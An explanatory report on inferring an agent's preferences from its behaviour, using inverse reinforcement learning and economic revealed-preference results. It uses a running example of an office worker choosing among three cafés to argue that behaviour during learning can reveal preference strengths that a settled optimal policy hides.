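# Why settled behaviour can hide preferences that behaviour during learning reveals

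## What does it mean to infer preferences from behaviour?

To infer preferences from behaviour is to work out what an agent wants from a record of what it does. The agent may be a person, a firm, an animal or a computer program. Economists estimate what buyers value from what they buy, and computer scientists try to work out an expert driver's aim from how the driver drives, so that they can build a machine with the same aim. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) adds the examples of labour economists who watch workers choose between job offers and health economists who study how physicians weigh risk against benefit. In each case, the observer has a log of decisions but no record of how much the agent valued the results.

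Some logs of an agent's behaviour cover the period when it is still learning which options are good, while others begin after it has settled on a way of acting. This report examines the claim that the early period can reveal preferences that the later one hides.

### Agents, rewards and policies

A *state* is the situation an agent is in, and an *action* is something it can do there. The action and chance together determine the next state. For a driver, being at a junction is a state, turning left is an action, and the traffic in the next street is partly luck. A *reward function* gives each action in each state a number representing how much the agent values taking that action there. A *policy* is the rule, possibly a random one, that the agent uses to pick an action in each state.

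Most agents value later rewards less than immediate ones. Researchers usually model this with *discounting*, which multiplies a reward that arrives $t$ steps from now by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, a reward of 1 two steps away is worth 0.81 today. An optimal policy maximises the expected total of discounted rewards. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that one action is generally best in each state, so an optimal agent has no reason to randomise. If the agent never takes its second-best action, an observer gets no direct evidence of how good that action is.

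The ordinary problem is to find a good policy given the reward function. The observer has the reverse problem of finding the rewards that would explain the states and actions she sees.

### One problem in two fields

Machine-learning researchers call the task of inferring preferences from behaviour *inverse reinforcement learning*, because it reverses reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error search for a policy when rewards are available. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) posed the task as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour.

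Economists have an older name for inferring preferences from behaviour, *revealed preference*. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choice and dropping mental states altogether. Economists have mostly declined to go that far, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Preferences* (2006). They still infer that someone who takes one thing when she could have had another likes the first at least as much as the second. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes inverse reinforcement learning and revealed preference as similar in spirit.

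Economics and machine learning are even more alike in how they model decisions that unfold over time. Both have to explain why people in what looks like the same situation choose differently, which a deterministic policy cannot do. Economists assume that each person's tastes are subject to small shocks that the observer cannot see, so a choice that is deterministic given the shocks looks random to the observer. Many machine-learning researchers assume instead that the agent places some value on randomness in its own policy. Kang proves that, with standard assumptions about the shocks and a matching bonus for randomness, the two models imply the same policy, so no amount of data on states and actions could distinguish them. This is a *Boltzmann policy*, in which the agent picks each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value times a constant, beta. A larger beta means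 less randomness.

An observer infers preferences instead of just copying the policy mainly because a policy describes what the agent does under present conditions, and the observer often wants to know what it would do under others. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars very heavily and has seldom changed the rate much, so economists could learn little about the effect of a cut from past variation in the tax. Economists instead estimated car owners' preferences from behaviour under the high tax, then computed what the same people would do under other rates. Their model implied that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on fuel would leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and reduce emissions.

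Engineers infer preferences for a similar reason. Google researchers estimated travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips and used them to recommend routes, which improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue what people want, have sometimes hoped for more. *What is ambitious value learning?* describes learning from human behaviour a utility function (roughly the same as a reward function) that captures what people care about. A system that had learned people's aims might serve those aims better than people do, while one that imitates people can at best match them.

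### Three cafés

Suppose an office worker who is new to a district eats lunch each day at one of three cafés, A, B and C. Her enjoyment varies from day to day, but it averages 1 at A, 0.5 at B and 0 at C. She does not know these averages when she arrives. A colleague sees which café she goes to but never learns how much she enjoyed lunch.

This is a *bandit* problem, named after the slot machine. The chooser repeatedly picks from fixed options, or "arms", each with an unknown average reward. The problem has only one state, because today's lunch does not change tomorrow's options. An option's *gap* is how far its average reward is below the best option's, so B has a gap of 0.5 and C has a gap of 1.

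Suppose she tries the cafés in rotation and drops one when its average has fallen clearly behind. In the first 12 days she visits each café four times. C is clearly behind by then, so she drops it. B is closer to A, and a run of good or bad lunches can hide the difference, so she alternates between the two for another 24 days before dropping B. These 36 days are her learning phase. Her visits to B and C during this phase are *exploration*, meaning that she goes there to find out how good they are, even when A already looks better. From day 37 her policy is settled, and she eats at A.

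Exploring loses her some reward. The total she has lost by not going to the best café from the start is called her *regret*. She loses 1 at each of her four lunches at C and 0.5 at each of her sixteen at B, so on average her regret is 12 by day 36. If she then settles on the best café, the total stops growing. Averaged over 100 days, it is 0.12 a day, and over 1,000 days it is 0.012. An agent whose average regret shrinks towards zero like this is called a *no-regret learner*, although its total regret need not be zero.

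*Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (Guo, Agrawal et al., 2022) calls the colleague's task the "inverse bandit" problem, which is to estimate the average rewards from the sequence of choices alone. Choices cannot reveal the overall level of the rewards, because any sensible learner would behave the same way if all three averages were 10 points higher. The paper therefore gives the observer the best arm's average, and notes that one could equally well estimate only the gaps between the averages.

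A reward function is *identifiable* from some kind of data if an unlimited amount of that data would single it out. The word concerns what the data could ever settle. A colleague with three days of notes may be unable to name her favourite café, but that is a shortage of data and more days will cure it. If he starts taking notes on day 37, he will write down A every day for as long as he likes, and he would have written the same had the averages been 1, 0.99 and 0.98, or had B and C changed places. No further days of the same kind will help him. (The proofs that this happens well beyond cafés come in the next section.)

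### What "preference" can mean

The colleague could be after several different things, all of which go by the name of preference.

The most modest thing to infer from a person's choices is her *ranking* of the options, such as A over B over C. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats preference this way, as an evaluation of one thing relative to another. Economists came to favour rankings after Vilfredo Pareto argued that nobody could measure pleasure accurately, so social scientists should say only which of two things a person likes better.

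The *strength* of a preference is how much more someone likes one option than another. Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, restored magnitudes by deriving numerical utilities from a person's preferences. The zero point and unit of these utilities are arbitrary, but it makes sense to say that one difference is twice another. Suppose the office worker is offered either a certain lunch at B or a ticket that sends her to A with probability $p$ and to C otherwise. If the averages for A, B and C are 1, 0.5 and 0, she should take the ticket whenever $p$ is above 0.5. If B's average were 0.9, she should take it only when $p$ is above 0.9, though her ranking would be the same. Guo and colleagues stress that inferring a ranking and inferring strengths are very different tasks for an observer. Sorting the options by how often the learner chose them is enough to rank them,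 but it doesn't measure the differences between them.

Another thing to infer is *what she would choose in new circumstances*. How much the colleague needs to know depends on what changes. If A closes, he needs only her ranking of B and C to predict where she will go. If A raises its prices, so that a lunch there is worth 0.6 less to her, he needs to know how much more she values A than the others. She will leave for B if B's average is 0.5, but stay if it is 0.3.

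The difficulty grows when there are many states. Rawat and Rust show that two reward functions can produce identical behaviour in one environment but different behaviour once the consequences of actions change, so a perfect fit to past behaviour does not guarantee a good forecast. But they also report that some predictions are the same under every reward function that fits the data, so an observer can make those predictions without knowing which function is the true one.

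How well an observer has done therefore depends on what he was asked to infer. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) score predictions by several standards. The weakest requires only that the inferred rewards identify the right best action, and the strongest requires them to be numerically close to the true rewards. They doubt that knowing the best action alone is of much practical use. It is plainly of little use for forecasting, because the colleague who knows only that A comes first cannot predict the next choice once A closes.

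### Settled, optimal and habitual

Her steady attendance at A does not prove that A is best for her. A policy is settled if it has stopped changing, and it can stop for reasons other than having found the best option. She might have had a few poor lunches at the best café early on and stopped going there. Or she might once have had good grounds for going to A and now go out of *habit*, which here means that the familiar situation triggers the action whatever its result is currently worth. As long as A's cook stays, an optimal agent and a habitual one behave identically. If the cook had left in the spring, the optimal agent would have noticed and switched cafés, while the habitual one would have kept going to A.

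In *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, Rubinstein and Salant (2008) imagine a person who knows what she wants but systematically acts to get as little of it as possible, perhaps by following a rule of thumb unrelated to her desires. Because her choices are consistent, an economist could write down a preference ordering that explains all of them, but it would be the reverse of what she wants. In a milder case, an employer receives two candidates' files in alphabetical order and picks whichever is on top. An observer who concludes that the employer thinks candidate A is better is mistaken, because the employer chose only by the order of the files.

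Examples like these show that consistent behaviour does not always reflect what an agent wants. How often the habits of real people and animals drift away from what they want is an experimental question, which a later section covers. "Settled", "optimal" and "habitual" mean different things. The mathematical results mostly concern settled policies that are optimal, so they describe the difficulties an observer faces even when the agent behaves optimally.

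### The claim, and where it came from

Suppose an agent has a fixed reward function that it doesn't know at first and learns about through experience. One observer sees its actions from the beginning, and another sees them only after its policy has settled. If the settled policy always takes the best action, the late observer can learn only which action is best in each state the agent visits, and what follows from that. More data of the same kind will add nothing. The early observer can learn more, including, in favourable cases, how much better each action is than the alternatives. This requires that the agent's exploration depend on the rewards it gets and that the observer know a good deal about how the agent explores.

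The claim depends on each of those conditions. For example, if the office worker had settled into a Boltzmann policy with beta equal to 2, she would still eat at A on about 67 per cent of days, at B on 24 per cent and at C on 9 per cent, and the late observer could learn a great deal from these proportions. The claim also concerns only what an observer can find out, and does not imply that beginners choose well. All 12 units of the office worker's regret fall in the first 36 days, which the late observer misses.

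In 1998, before most of the work on inverse reinforcement learning, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, described the goal as finding the reward function an agent is optimising from measurements of its behaviour over time. In the same paper, *Learning agents for uncertain environments*, he asked, as Guo and colleagues quote him, whether this could be done "by observation during, rather than after, learning". Two years later he and Ng framed the problem around optimal behaviour, and much of the field followed them. Guo and colleagues returned to the 1998 question for bandits. Abdel Sadek and colleagues, now including Russell, have taken it up for learners in general. Their example is a film service whose user is still trying out genres and hasn't yet discovered that she likes thrillers best.

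## Why do many different preferences fit one settled policy?

Once the office worker has settled on A, a colleague who starts taking notes will write down A every day, whatever the worker thinks of B and C. A similar ambiguity arises in problems with any number of states, and researchers have worked out exactly which reward functions are consistent with a settled policy. Their theorems assume that the observer has unlimited data, knows where each action tends to lead and how heavily the agent discounts the future, and lacks only the reward function.

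### An agent that always takes the best action

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell stated the condition that a reward function must meet for a given policy to be optimal. In its simplest form, the reward depends only on the state. Write $R$ for the list of rewards, one for each state, and $a_1$ for whichever action the policy takes in a state. The policy is optimal if, for every other action $a$,

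$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)\,(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \;\ge\; 0.$$

Here $P_{a_1}$ is a table with one row for each state, and each row lists the chances of moving from that state to every state after action $a_1$. $P_a$ is the same table for action $a$, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $I$ is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. Multiplying $R$ by $(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}$ adds up the reward now, the discounted reward expected one step later, and so on. This gives the *value* of each state, which is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it starts there and follows its policy. The inequality must hold in every row.

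The chosen action must lead to next states that are, on average, at least as valuable as those any other action leads to. Oh's robotics lecture at Seoul National University, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives this condition. The best action maximises the current reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The current reward is the same whatever the agent does, so it drops out of the comparison.

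Any behaviour is consistent with a constant reward, which describes an agent with no preference between states. If every state gives a reward of $c$ per step, every state has the value $c/(1-\gamma)$, so all actions lead to equally valuable states and the two sides of the comparison are equal. The observer can exclude this case by requiring the chosen action to be strictly better than the rest, but that doesn't help much, because strict inequalities still hold after small enough changes to any of the rewards.

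Another change that always passes is *potential shaping*. For this, let the reward depend on the action and the next state as well. Give each state $s$ a score, $\Phi(s)$, and add to the reward for every move from $s$ to $s'$ the amount

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Shaping adds a state's score to the total when the agent arrives and subtracts it when the agent leaves. Over a long run of moves, these terms cancel after discounting, except for the starting state's score, which is only subtracted. No policy can change that score, so shaping changes every policy's total by the same amount and the best policy stays the best. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this holds in every environment.

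Course slides from the University of Toronto give a small example without discounting. Each step has a reward of −1, and each state nearer the goal has a score 3 higher than the last. Adding the change in score to the reward gives 2 for a step forward and −4 for a step back, so going forward and back still totals −2. The slides contrast this with a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, who rewarded an agent for driving towards a goal but did not penalise it for driving away. The agent drove in circles, because driving away did not cancel the bonus and so the best policy changed.

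Constant rewards and shaping are only part of what an optimal policy leaves open about the reward function. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) characterises all the reward functions that share a given set of best actions. To construct one, we choose any number $\Psi(s)$ for each state and set the expected reward of each best action to $\Psi(s)$ minus the discounted expected $\Psi$ of the next state. We then set the expected reward of every other action below the value the same formula gives for that action, by any positive amount. Every reward function constructed this way has the given best actions, and no other reward function does.

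Suppose there are $n$ states with $k$ actions each, and only one action is best in each state. The observer then has $nk$ rewards to find. The recipe leaves $n$ values of $\Psi$ and $n(k-1)$ penalties free, which is also $nk$ numbers. So the observer has learned only a set of inequalities on the rewards, which doesn't fix the value of any of them.

In the café example there is only one state, so $\Psi$ only sets the overall level of the rewards. The penalties for B and C can be any positive numbers, so her daily lunch at A fits every set of averages that puts A first. Three cafés can be ranked in six ways without ties, and even if the colleague watched her forever, two of those rankings would still be possible.

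Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy and proposed to address it by choosing the reward that fits the observed policy and most sharply separates it from the alternatives. If rewards must lie between 0 and 1, that rule gives A a reward of 1 and both B and C a reward of 0. This is a single answer, but it is wrong about B, and no amount of data would correct it, because B got the lowest reward from the rule and not from her behaviour.

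The observer knows even less about places the agent never goes. Skalse and colleagues show that the rewards there can be almost anything, as long as none is high enough to justify a detour. Someone who watches a commuter bypass the old town every morning can infer that she prefers not to drive through it, but not which of its streets she would choose if she had to.

### An agent that keeps some randomness

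An agent that sometimes takes inferior actions is easier to read. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out how much easier for an agent that values some randomness in its own choices. At each step it receives its ordinary reward plus $\lambda$ times the *entropy* of its policy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its choices. Its best policy is then a Boltzmann policy with beta equal to $1/\lambda$:

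$$\pi(a\mid s) = \exp\!\left(\frac{Q(s,a) - V(s)}{\lambda}\right).$$

The left-hand side is the probability of action $a$ in state $s$. $V(s)$ is the value of the state, now including the entropy bonus. $Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ there and following the policy afterwards, so it equals the immediate reward $r(s,a)$ plus the discounted expected value of the next state, $\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$. Put that in place of $Q$, take logarithms and rearrange, and the result is

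$$r(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a\mid s) + V(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')\mid s,a].$$

The observer can work out the first term on the right, because he knows $\lambda$ and can find the probabilities by counting. But he doesn't know $V$, and Cao and colleagues proved that every $V$ is consistent with the behaviour he has seen. Whatever function of the state he picks as $V$, he can compute $r$ from the formula, and an agent with that reward function will behave exactly as observed and have $V$ as its value function.

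To show that the chosen function is the true value function for the constructed reward, let $g$ be the true value function minus the chosen one, divided by $\lambda$. The equation that defines values makes $\exp g(s)$ an average of $\exp(\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[g(s')])$ over the agent's actions. This average cannot exceed $\exp(\gamma \max g)$, so at the state where $g$ is largest, $\max g \le \gamma \max g$. Since $\gamma$ is below 1, $\max g$ cannot be positive. The same argument at the state where $g$ is smallest shows that $\min g$ cannot be negative. Therefore $g$ is zero everywhere, and the two functions are the same.

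The probabilities of the $k$ actions in each state must add up to 1, so the observer gets $n(k-1)$ independent numbers from the policy to work out the $nk$ rewards. That leaves $n$ free choices, one for each state, whereas the deterministic agent's policy left all $nk$ free.

What he recovers is the comparison between actions in the same state. $V(s)$ is common to both, so it cancels:

$$\lambda \log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi(a'\mid s)} = Q(s,a) - Q(s,a').$$

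In the café example, the differences in value are all the colleague needs, because today's choice has no effect on tomorrow and each difference equals the gap in how much the office worker likes the two cafés. With beta equal to 2, the office worker's shares were about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. Half the natural logarithm of 67/24 is 0.51, and half that of 67/9 is 1.00, so even with rounded percentages the colleague gets very close to the true gaps of 0.5 and 1.

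When actions have consequences, he cannot tell how much of an action's value comes from the action itself and how much from what follows. Suppose the way back from B runs through a park, while the way back from A runs along a street she is indifferent to. Lunch at B might be worth 0.5 to her and the walk through the park nothing, or lunch at B might be worth −0.4 and the walk 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, a walk worth 1 one step later adds 0.9, so B comes to 0.5 in both cases and she behaves identically. (The second reward function is the first with potential shaping, where the park has a score of −1.) If the council then closes the park, she has to come back from B along the street. With beta still at 2, she will eat at B about 37 times for every 100 lunches at A in the first case, and about 6 times in the second.

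Skalse and colleagues found just one further ambiguity in a Boltzmann policy, which arises when rewards depend on how an action turns out. Lunch at A may be worth 1 every day, or it may be worth 2 on the half of days when the regular chef is in and 0 on the rest. She chooses before she knows who is cooking, so only the average affects her choice, and it is 1 in both cases. They also showed that the same two ambiguities remain whether the agent calculates values by allowing for its own future randomness or by assuming that it will act optimally from then on.

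Economists had reached a parallel result in the study of dynamic discrete choice, which concerns repeated choices among a few options with lasting consequences. Rawat and Rust credit it to work by Hotz and Miller in 1993, Rust in 1994, and Magnac and Thesmar in 2002. Choice probabilities determine the differences in value between actions but not the values themselves, and the reward functions consistent with them differ by potential shaping. Economists usually resolve this by assuming they know the reward of one "anchor" action in every state, which supplies the $n$ missing numbers. For example, researchers studying readers of serialised fiction assumed that a reader who quits gets zero reward from then on. If the anchor is wrong, the inferred rewards will be wrong too, but the model will still fit the observed choices perfectly.

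Some machine-learning methods implicitly make an assumption of this kind. Cao and colleagues point out that many of them in effect treat the reward as $\lambda \log \pi$. The formula gives this reward if $V$ is the same in every state, which amounts to assuming that the agent never looks ahead.

### What a deadline adds

The missing numbers can sometimes be recovered. In *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021) object that the standard example of a constant reward, which fits any optimal behaviour, has misled people into thinking the problem can never be solved. They studied an agent that values randomness, makes a fixed number of decisions from a known starting point, and has rewards that stay the same throughout. In its environment, each action has one certain result.

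Such an agent follows each route with probability proportional to the exponential of the route's total reward. The observer can work out from the frequencies how much better one whole route is than another, but then has to work out the individual rewards from the totals. This is like working out the price of each dish from bills that show only what was ordered and the total. It can be done if the orders combine the dishes in enough different ways.

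Kim and colleagues showed that an observer can find every reward, up to a single constant added to all of them, if the agent makes enough decisions and the map of possible moves meets two conditions. First, there must be some number of steps after which the agent could be taking any action in any state. Second, the map must be aperiodic, meaning that no whole number above 1 divides the length of every loop in it.

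Strict alternation shows why loops matter. Suppose that every lunch is followed by an evening and every evening by a lunch, and that the discount factor is 0.9. If every lunch were worth 0.9 more and every evening 1 less, the discounted changes would cancel over each lunch and the evening after it, so nothing she does could reveal which set of values she has. If she could sometimes skip an evening, the changes would no longer always cancel, and her choices would reveal the difference.

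The deadline makes this possible, even though Cao and colleagues proved that, without one, any $V$ is consistent with the agent's policy. At the last decision, the agent's choices reflect only immediate rewards, whereas its earlier choices also reflect where it wants to end up. By comparing the two, an observer can begin to separate immediate rewards from future ones. Even after the agent has finished learning, its policy still varies with the time left. An agent that has no deadline and always acts the same way offers no such comparison, and the theorem applies to it however the environment is laid out.

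Randomness in the environment can hide an agent's preferences. Kim and colleagues imagine an environment in which the next state is random, whatever the agent does, and one state is worth 10 more than the others. The agent can't reach that state more often, so it chooses every action equally often, just as it would if all states were worth the same. Cao and colleagues extended the positive result to environments with some randomness, provided that the agent's actions change how long it spends in each state in sufficiently varied ways.

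### How much randomness is enough?

These results assume that the observer knows the exact probability of every action. In practice, the observer has to estimate these probabilities by counting how often each action occurs, which takes a long time for rare actions.

Suppose the office worker has settled into a Boltzmann policy with beta equal to 10. For every lunch at A, she has $e^{-5}$ lunches at B and $e^{-10}$ at C. She goes to B about once in 149 days and to C about once in 22,000 days, or 61 years. C's gap is identifiable in principle, but estimating it would take longer than the colleague's career. After 1,000 lunches, there is a 96 per cent chance that he has not seen her at C. He could then be fairly confident that she goes there on fewer than 3 days in 1,000, and so that C's gap is at least 0.58. He could not set an upper limit, because even a gap of 60 would fit what he has seen.

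The table gives the same calculation for other values of beta. The last column shows roughly how many lunches he would need to watch to estimate C's gap to within 0.1, with about 95 per cent confidence.

| Beta | Share at A | Share at B | Share at C | Lunches needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 35% | 33% | 32% | 240,000 |
| 2 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 1,300 |
| 5 | 92% | 8% | 0.6% | 2,600 |
| 10 | 99.3% | 0.7% | 0.0045% | 89,000 |

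As beta grows without limit, the policy approaches the deterministic one and the number of lunches needed grows to infinity. So how much a settled policy hides preferences depends on how random the policy is. The first row shows that too much randomness also makes preferences hard to detect. At a beta of 0.1 she visits all three cafés often, but her preferences affect her choices so little that the colleague needs a huge sample to detect the effect.

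The table also applies only if he knows beta. If he doesn't, he can learn only beta multiplied by each gap. Gaps of 0.5 and 1 with a beta of 2 produce the same choices as gaps of 0.25 and 0.5 with a beta of 4. He would still know that C's gap is twice B's, which he couldn't learn from someone who always eats at A.

Random choices reveal how much she likes each option only if the randomness depends on how much she likes them. Imagine that she goes to A on 90 per cent of days and otherwise tosses a coin between B and C. This is much more random than the Boltzmann policy with beta equal to 10, yet the colleague learns only that A is her favourite, because the coin toss doesn't depend on how much she likes B and C. Skalse and colleagues make a related point about people who compare pairs of options. A judge who makes Boltzmann errors, going wrong more often when the options are close, reveals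 how far apart they are, while one who never errs reveals only their order.

### When the ambiguity matters

An observer who cannot identify the true reward function may not need to. Skalse and colleagues propose that the data are good enough for a given use if every reward function that fits them gives the same answer. For example, someone who watches a Boltzmann agent and wants the best policy for that same environment can ignore potential shaping, because all the candidate reward functions recommend the same actions. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish imitation from understanding. If an engineer wants a machine to copy an expert, false inferred rewards don't matter as long as the machine performs well, but they do matter to someone who wants to know what a person actually prefers.

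False preferences that fit the old behaviour can lead to wrong predictions when the environment changes, as the closure of the park showed. Similarly, if the chef starts working every day, lunch at A either stays at 1 or rises to 2, and the old record doesn't show which. Skalse and colleagues proved a general version of this. If a change alters the likely results of an action, then for any expected reward we choose, some reward function fits all the old behaviour and gives the action that expected reward in the new environment. The proof relies on rewards that can depend on the next state, so the result is less of a concern where the observer has good reason to rule that out. Watching the agent in several environments can also remove much of the ambiguity, as a later section discusses.

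All of this assumes that the observer knows how the agent turns rewards into actions. With people, one doubtful assumption is that they discount exponentially, weighting a reward $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$. In experiments, people behave more as if the weight were $1/(1+kt)$, with $k$ a constant. This is *hyperbolic* discounting, and it can make a person's plans inconsistent over time. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of a gym. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and the benefits, which arrive a step after exercising, are worth 30. With $k = 1$, a person at home values joining and then exercising at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so she prefers it to staying at home. Once she has joined, she values exercising at −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she would rather go home.

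What she does depends on how she handles the conflict. A "resolute" person sticks to the original plan and exercises. A "naive" one joins, then goes home. A "sophisticated" one foresees that she would go home and never joins. Skalse and Abate proved that an observer of a Boltzmann version of the naive or sophisticated agent can't distinguish between rewards that differ only by that agent's own form of potential shaping. They also proved that, in nearly every environment with a bounded number of steps, someone observing a person of any of the three types cannot in general work out what she would do if she discounted the future consistently.

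Suppose instead that the naive gym-goer enjoys signing up, which is worth 1 to her, that exercising costs her 2, and that its benefits are worth only 2. From home, joining is again worth 1, because she now plans to go straight home afterwards. Once she has joined, exercising is worth −2 + 2/2 = −1, as before. She therefore behaves identically in both versions, down to how often she lapses. But if she discounted consistently, with a factor of 0.9 per step, she would exercise in the first version and go home in the second. Daily reminders to go to the gym would help her in the first version but only annoy her in the second.

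## How does exploration show the strength of a preference?

A colleague who has watched the office worker since day 1 has more evidence than one who starts on day 37, because he saw her give up C after four lunches there and B after sixteen. Suppose he also knows that she drops a café once its average is at least $2/\sqrt{n}$ below the leader's, where $n$ is the number of times she has tried each. Then he can work out that C must have been about $2/\sqrt{4} = 1$ behind when she dropped it and B about $2/\sqrt{16} = 0.5$ behind, which are the true gaps.

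The example gives exact answers only because it ignores luck. If her enjoyment varies much from day to day, four lunches are too few to judge a café. Guo and colleagues proved that the method still works with luck included, provided the learner is cautious enough, and worked out how accurate it can be. In their inverse bandit problem, the observer knows the learner's rule but sees none of the rewards.

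### When a learner gives up on an option

One cautious rule is *successive elimination*. A learner who expects to make $T$ choices in all does the following:

1. She tries every remaining option once.
2. She updates each option's average reward and works out a confidence width, $C = \sqrt{2\log T/n}$, where $n$ is the number of times she has tried each remaining option and the logarithm is natural.
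3. She drops any option whose average is at least $2C$ below the highest average.
4. She repeats these steps until one option is left, and then chooses that one for the remaining rounds.

The confidence width $C$ allows for luck. Each average is very likely to be within $C$ of its true value, so when two averages are $2C$ apart, luck is an unlikely explanation. The width shrinks as $n$ grows, so she notices large gaps sooner than small ones.

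To turn this into an estimate, take two options and let $D_n$ be the difference between their averages after $n$ tries of each. If she drops the worse one at that point, $D_n$ is at least $2C_n$. She did not drop it a round earlier, so $D_{n-1}$ was less than $2C_{n-1}$. When $n$ is large, one more try hardly changes the averages or the width, so $D_n$ must be close to $2C_n$. After that many tries the averages are also close to the true ones, so $D_n$ is close to the true gap, $\Delta$. Therefore

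$$\Delta \approx 2C_n = 2\sqrt{\frac{2\log T}{n}}.$$

The observer knows $T$ and finds $n$ by counting her visits to the option up to the last one. He then estimates the gap as twice the confidence width when she last chose the option.

Rearranging gives $n \approx 8\log T/\Delta^2$. For 10,000 rounds, $\log T$ is 9.21, so she drops an option with a gap of 0.5 after about 295 tries and one with a gap of 1 after about 74. Halving the gap quadruples the number of tries. If the standard deviation of her enjoyment is 1, the observer's estimate will typically be off by chance by about 0.08 for the smaller gap and 0.16 for the larger, about 16 per cent of the gap in both cases.

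An *upper-confidence-bound* learner never drops an option for good. In each round she adds a confidence width, $\sqrt{2\log T/n_i}$, to each option's average, where $n_i$ is the number of times she has tried that option, and chooses the option with the highest total. An option's total can be high because its average is high or because she has seldom tried it. As she keeps choosing the best option, its width shrinks, which gradually lowers its total until another option's is higher. She tries that one again, its width shrinks, and she goes back to the best option. Over 10,000 lunches she would eat at B about 62 times and at C about 17 times, with the visits spread over the whole period.

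The observer can still estimate the gap from the last time she chose B and then returned to A. When she chose B, its total was at least as high as A's, so A's lead in average enjoyment was at most B's width minus A's. When she returned to A, its total was at least as high as B's, so A's lead was at least that difference. The lead must therefore have been close to the difference between the widths. After 62 lunches at B and more than 9,900 at A, B's width is 0.54 and A's is 0.04, which gives the correct gap of 0.5.

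### The learner's losses set the observer's accuracy

No observer can do much better than this. Guo and colleagues considered options that pay either 1 or 0, with averages between ¼ and ¾. They proved that for any learner, any such problem and any inferior option $i$, there is a second, very similar problem such that in at least one of the two the observer's expected error is at least

$$\frac{1}{16}\min\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[n_i]}},\,1\right),$$

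where $\mathbb{E}[n_i]$ is the expected number of times the learner tries the option in the original problem. The reason is that the learner herself has only $n_i$ noisy rewards from that option, and these cannot distinguish averages that differ by much less than $1/\sqrt{n_i}$. The observer sees only the choices she based on those rewards, so he can't learn more about the option from them than she has.

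For both kinds of learner, the estimators come close to this limit. With $K$ options, their expected error is at most a constant times

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(\mathbb{E}[n_i]\sqrt{K})}{\mathbb{E}[n_i]}}.$$

This matches the lower bound apart from the logarithm. An observer who could see the rewards would average them and also have an error of about $1/\sqrt{n_i}$. So an observer who knows the rule loses surprisingly little accuracy by not seeing the rewards.

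But a good learner rarely tries inferior options. If she is efficient, meaning that her regret grows only as fast as $\log T$, the number of times she tries each inferior option also grows only that fast, and the observer's error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{\log T}$. Going from 10,000 rounds to 100 million only doubles the logarithm, so the bound on his error improves by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ (about 1.4). To halve the error, he would need $10^{16}$ rounds. The gaps are identifiable in the sense that the error eventually vanishes, but after the first few thousand rounds the observer gains very little by waiting.

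The colleague gains much more if the office worker learns less efficiently. With two options, her regret is the gap $\Delta$ between them times the number of times she tries the worse one, so the best achievable error is roughly $\sqrt{\Delta/\text{regret}}$, and quadrupling the regret halves the error. Guo and colleagues varied the learner's caution by replacing $\log T$ in the confidence width with $(T^\alpha - 1)/\alpha$, which makes her regret grow like $T^\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.25$ and 10,000 rounds, this term rises from 9.2 to 36. If the office worker used successive elimination, she would then eat at B about 1,150 times and at C about 290 times before dropping each. Her regret would rise from about 220 to about 860, and the colleague's errors would be half as large. Continuing to 100 million rounds would reduce them by a further factor of 3.3.

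### What the observer must know about the rule

The observer can rank the options from counts alone, but needs to know the learner's rule to estimate the gaps. An efficient learner tries an option with gap $\Delta$ a number of times roughly proportional to $\log T/\Delta^2$, so the gap of an option tried $n$ times is roughly a constant times $\sqrt{\log T/n}$, and the constant depends on the rule. Suppose the office worker eats at C 74 times in 10,000 lunches. C's gap is about 1 if she uses successive elimination, but only about 0.46 if she uses upper confidence bounds.

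The colleague can't find out which it is by collecting more data. Both learners' counts grow in proportion to $\log T$, so the two readings stay about a factor of two apart however long the colleague watches. Statisticians would say the estimate is not *consistent*, because its error doesn't shrink to zero as the data grow.

If the colleague knows that she uses successive elimination but not how wide she makes her confidence margins, his estimates of the gaps will all be off by the same factor. He can still conclude that C's gap is twice B's, since she gave B four times as many chances. Similarly, someone who watches a Boltzmann agent without knowing beta can infer the relative sizes of the gaps but not their absolute sizes.

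Guo and colleagues also describe a learner whose exploration is useless to an observer. An *explore-then-commit* learner chooses at random for about $T^{2/3}$ rounds, then picks whichever option has the highest average and stays with it. For 10,000 lunches, that means 464 random ones. She counts as a no-regret learner, but her experiences during those 464 days don't affect where she eats until they are over. From day 465 the colleague knows which café looked best to her, but he learns almost nothing else. He can't rank the other two, because chance alone determined how often she went to each.

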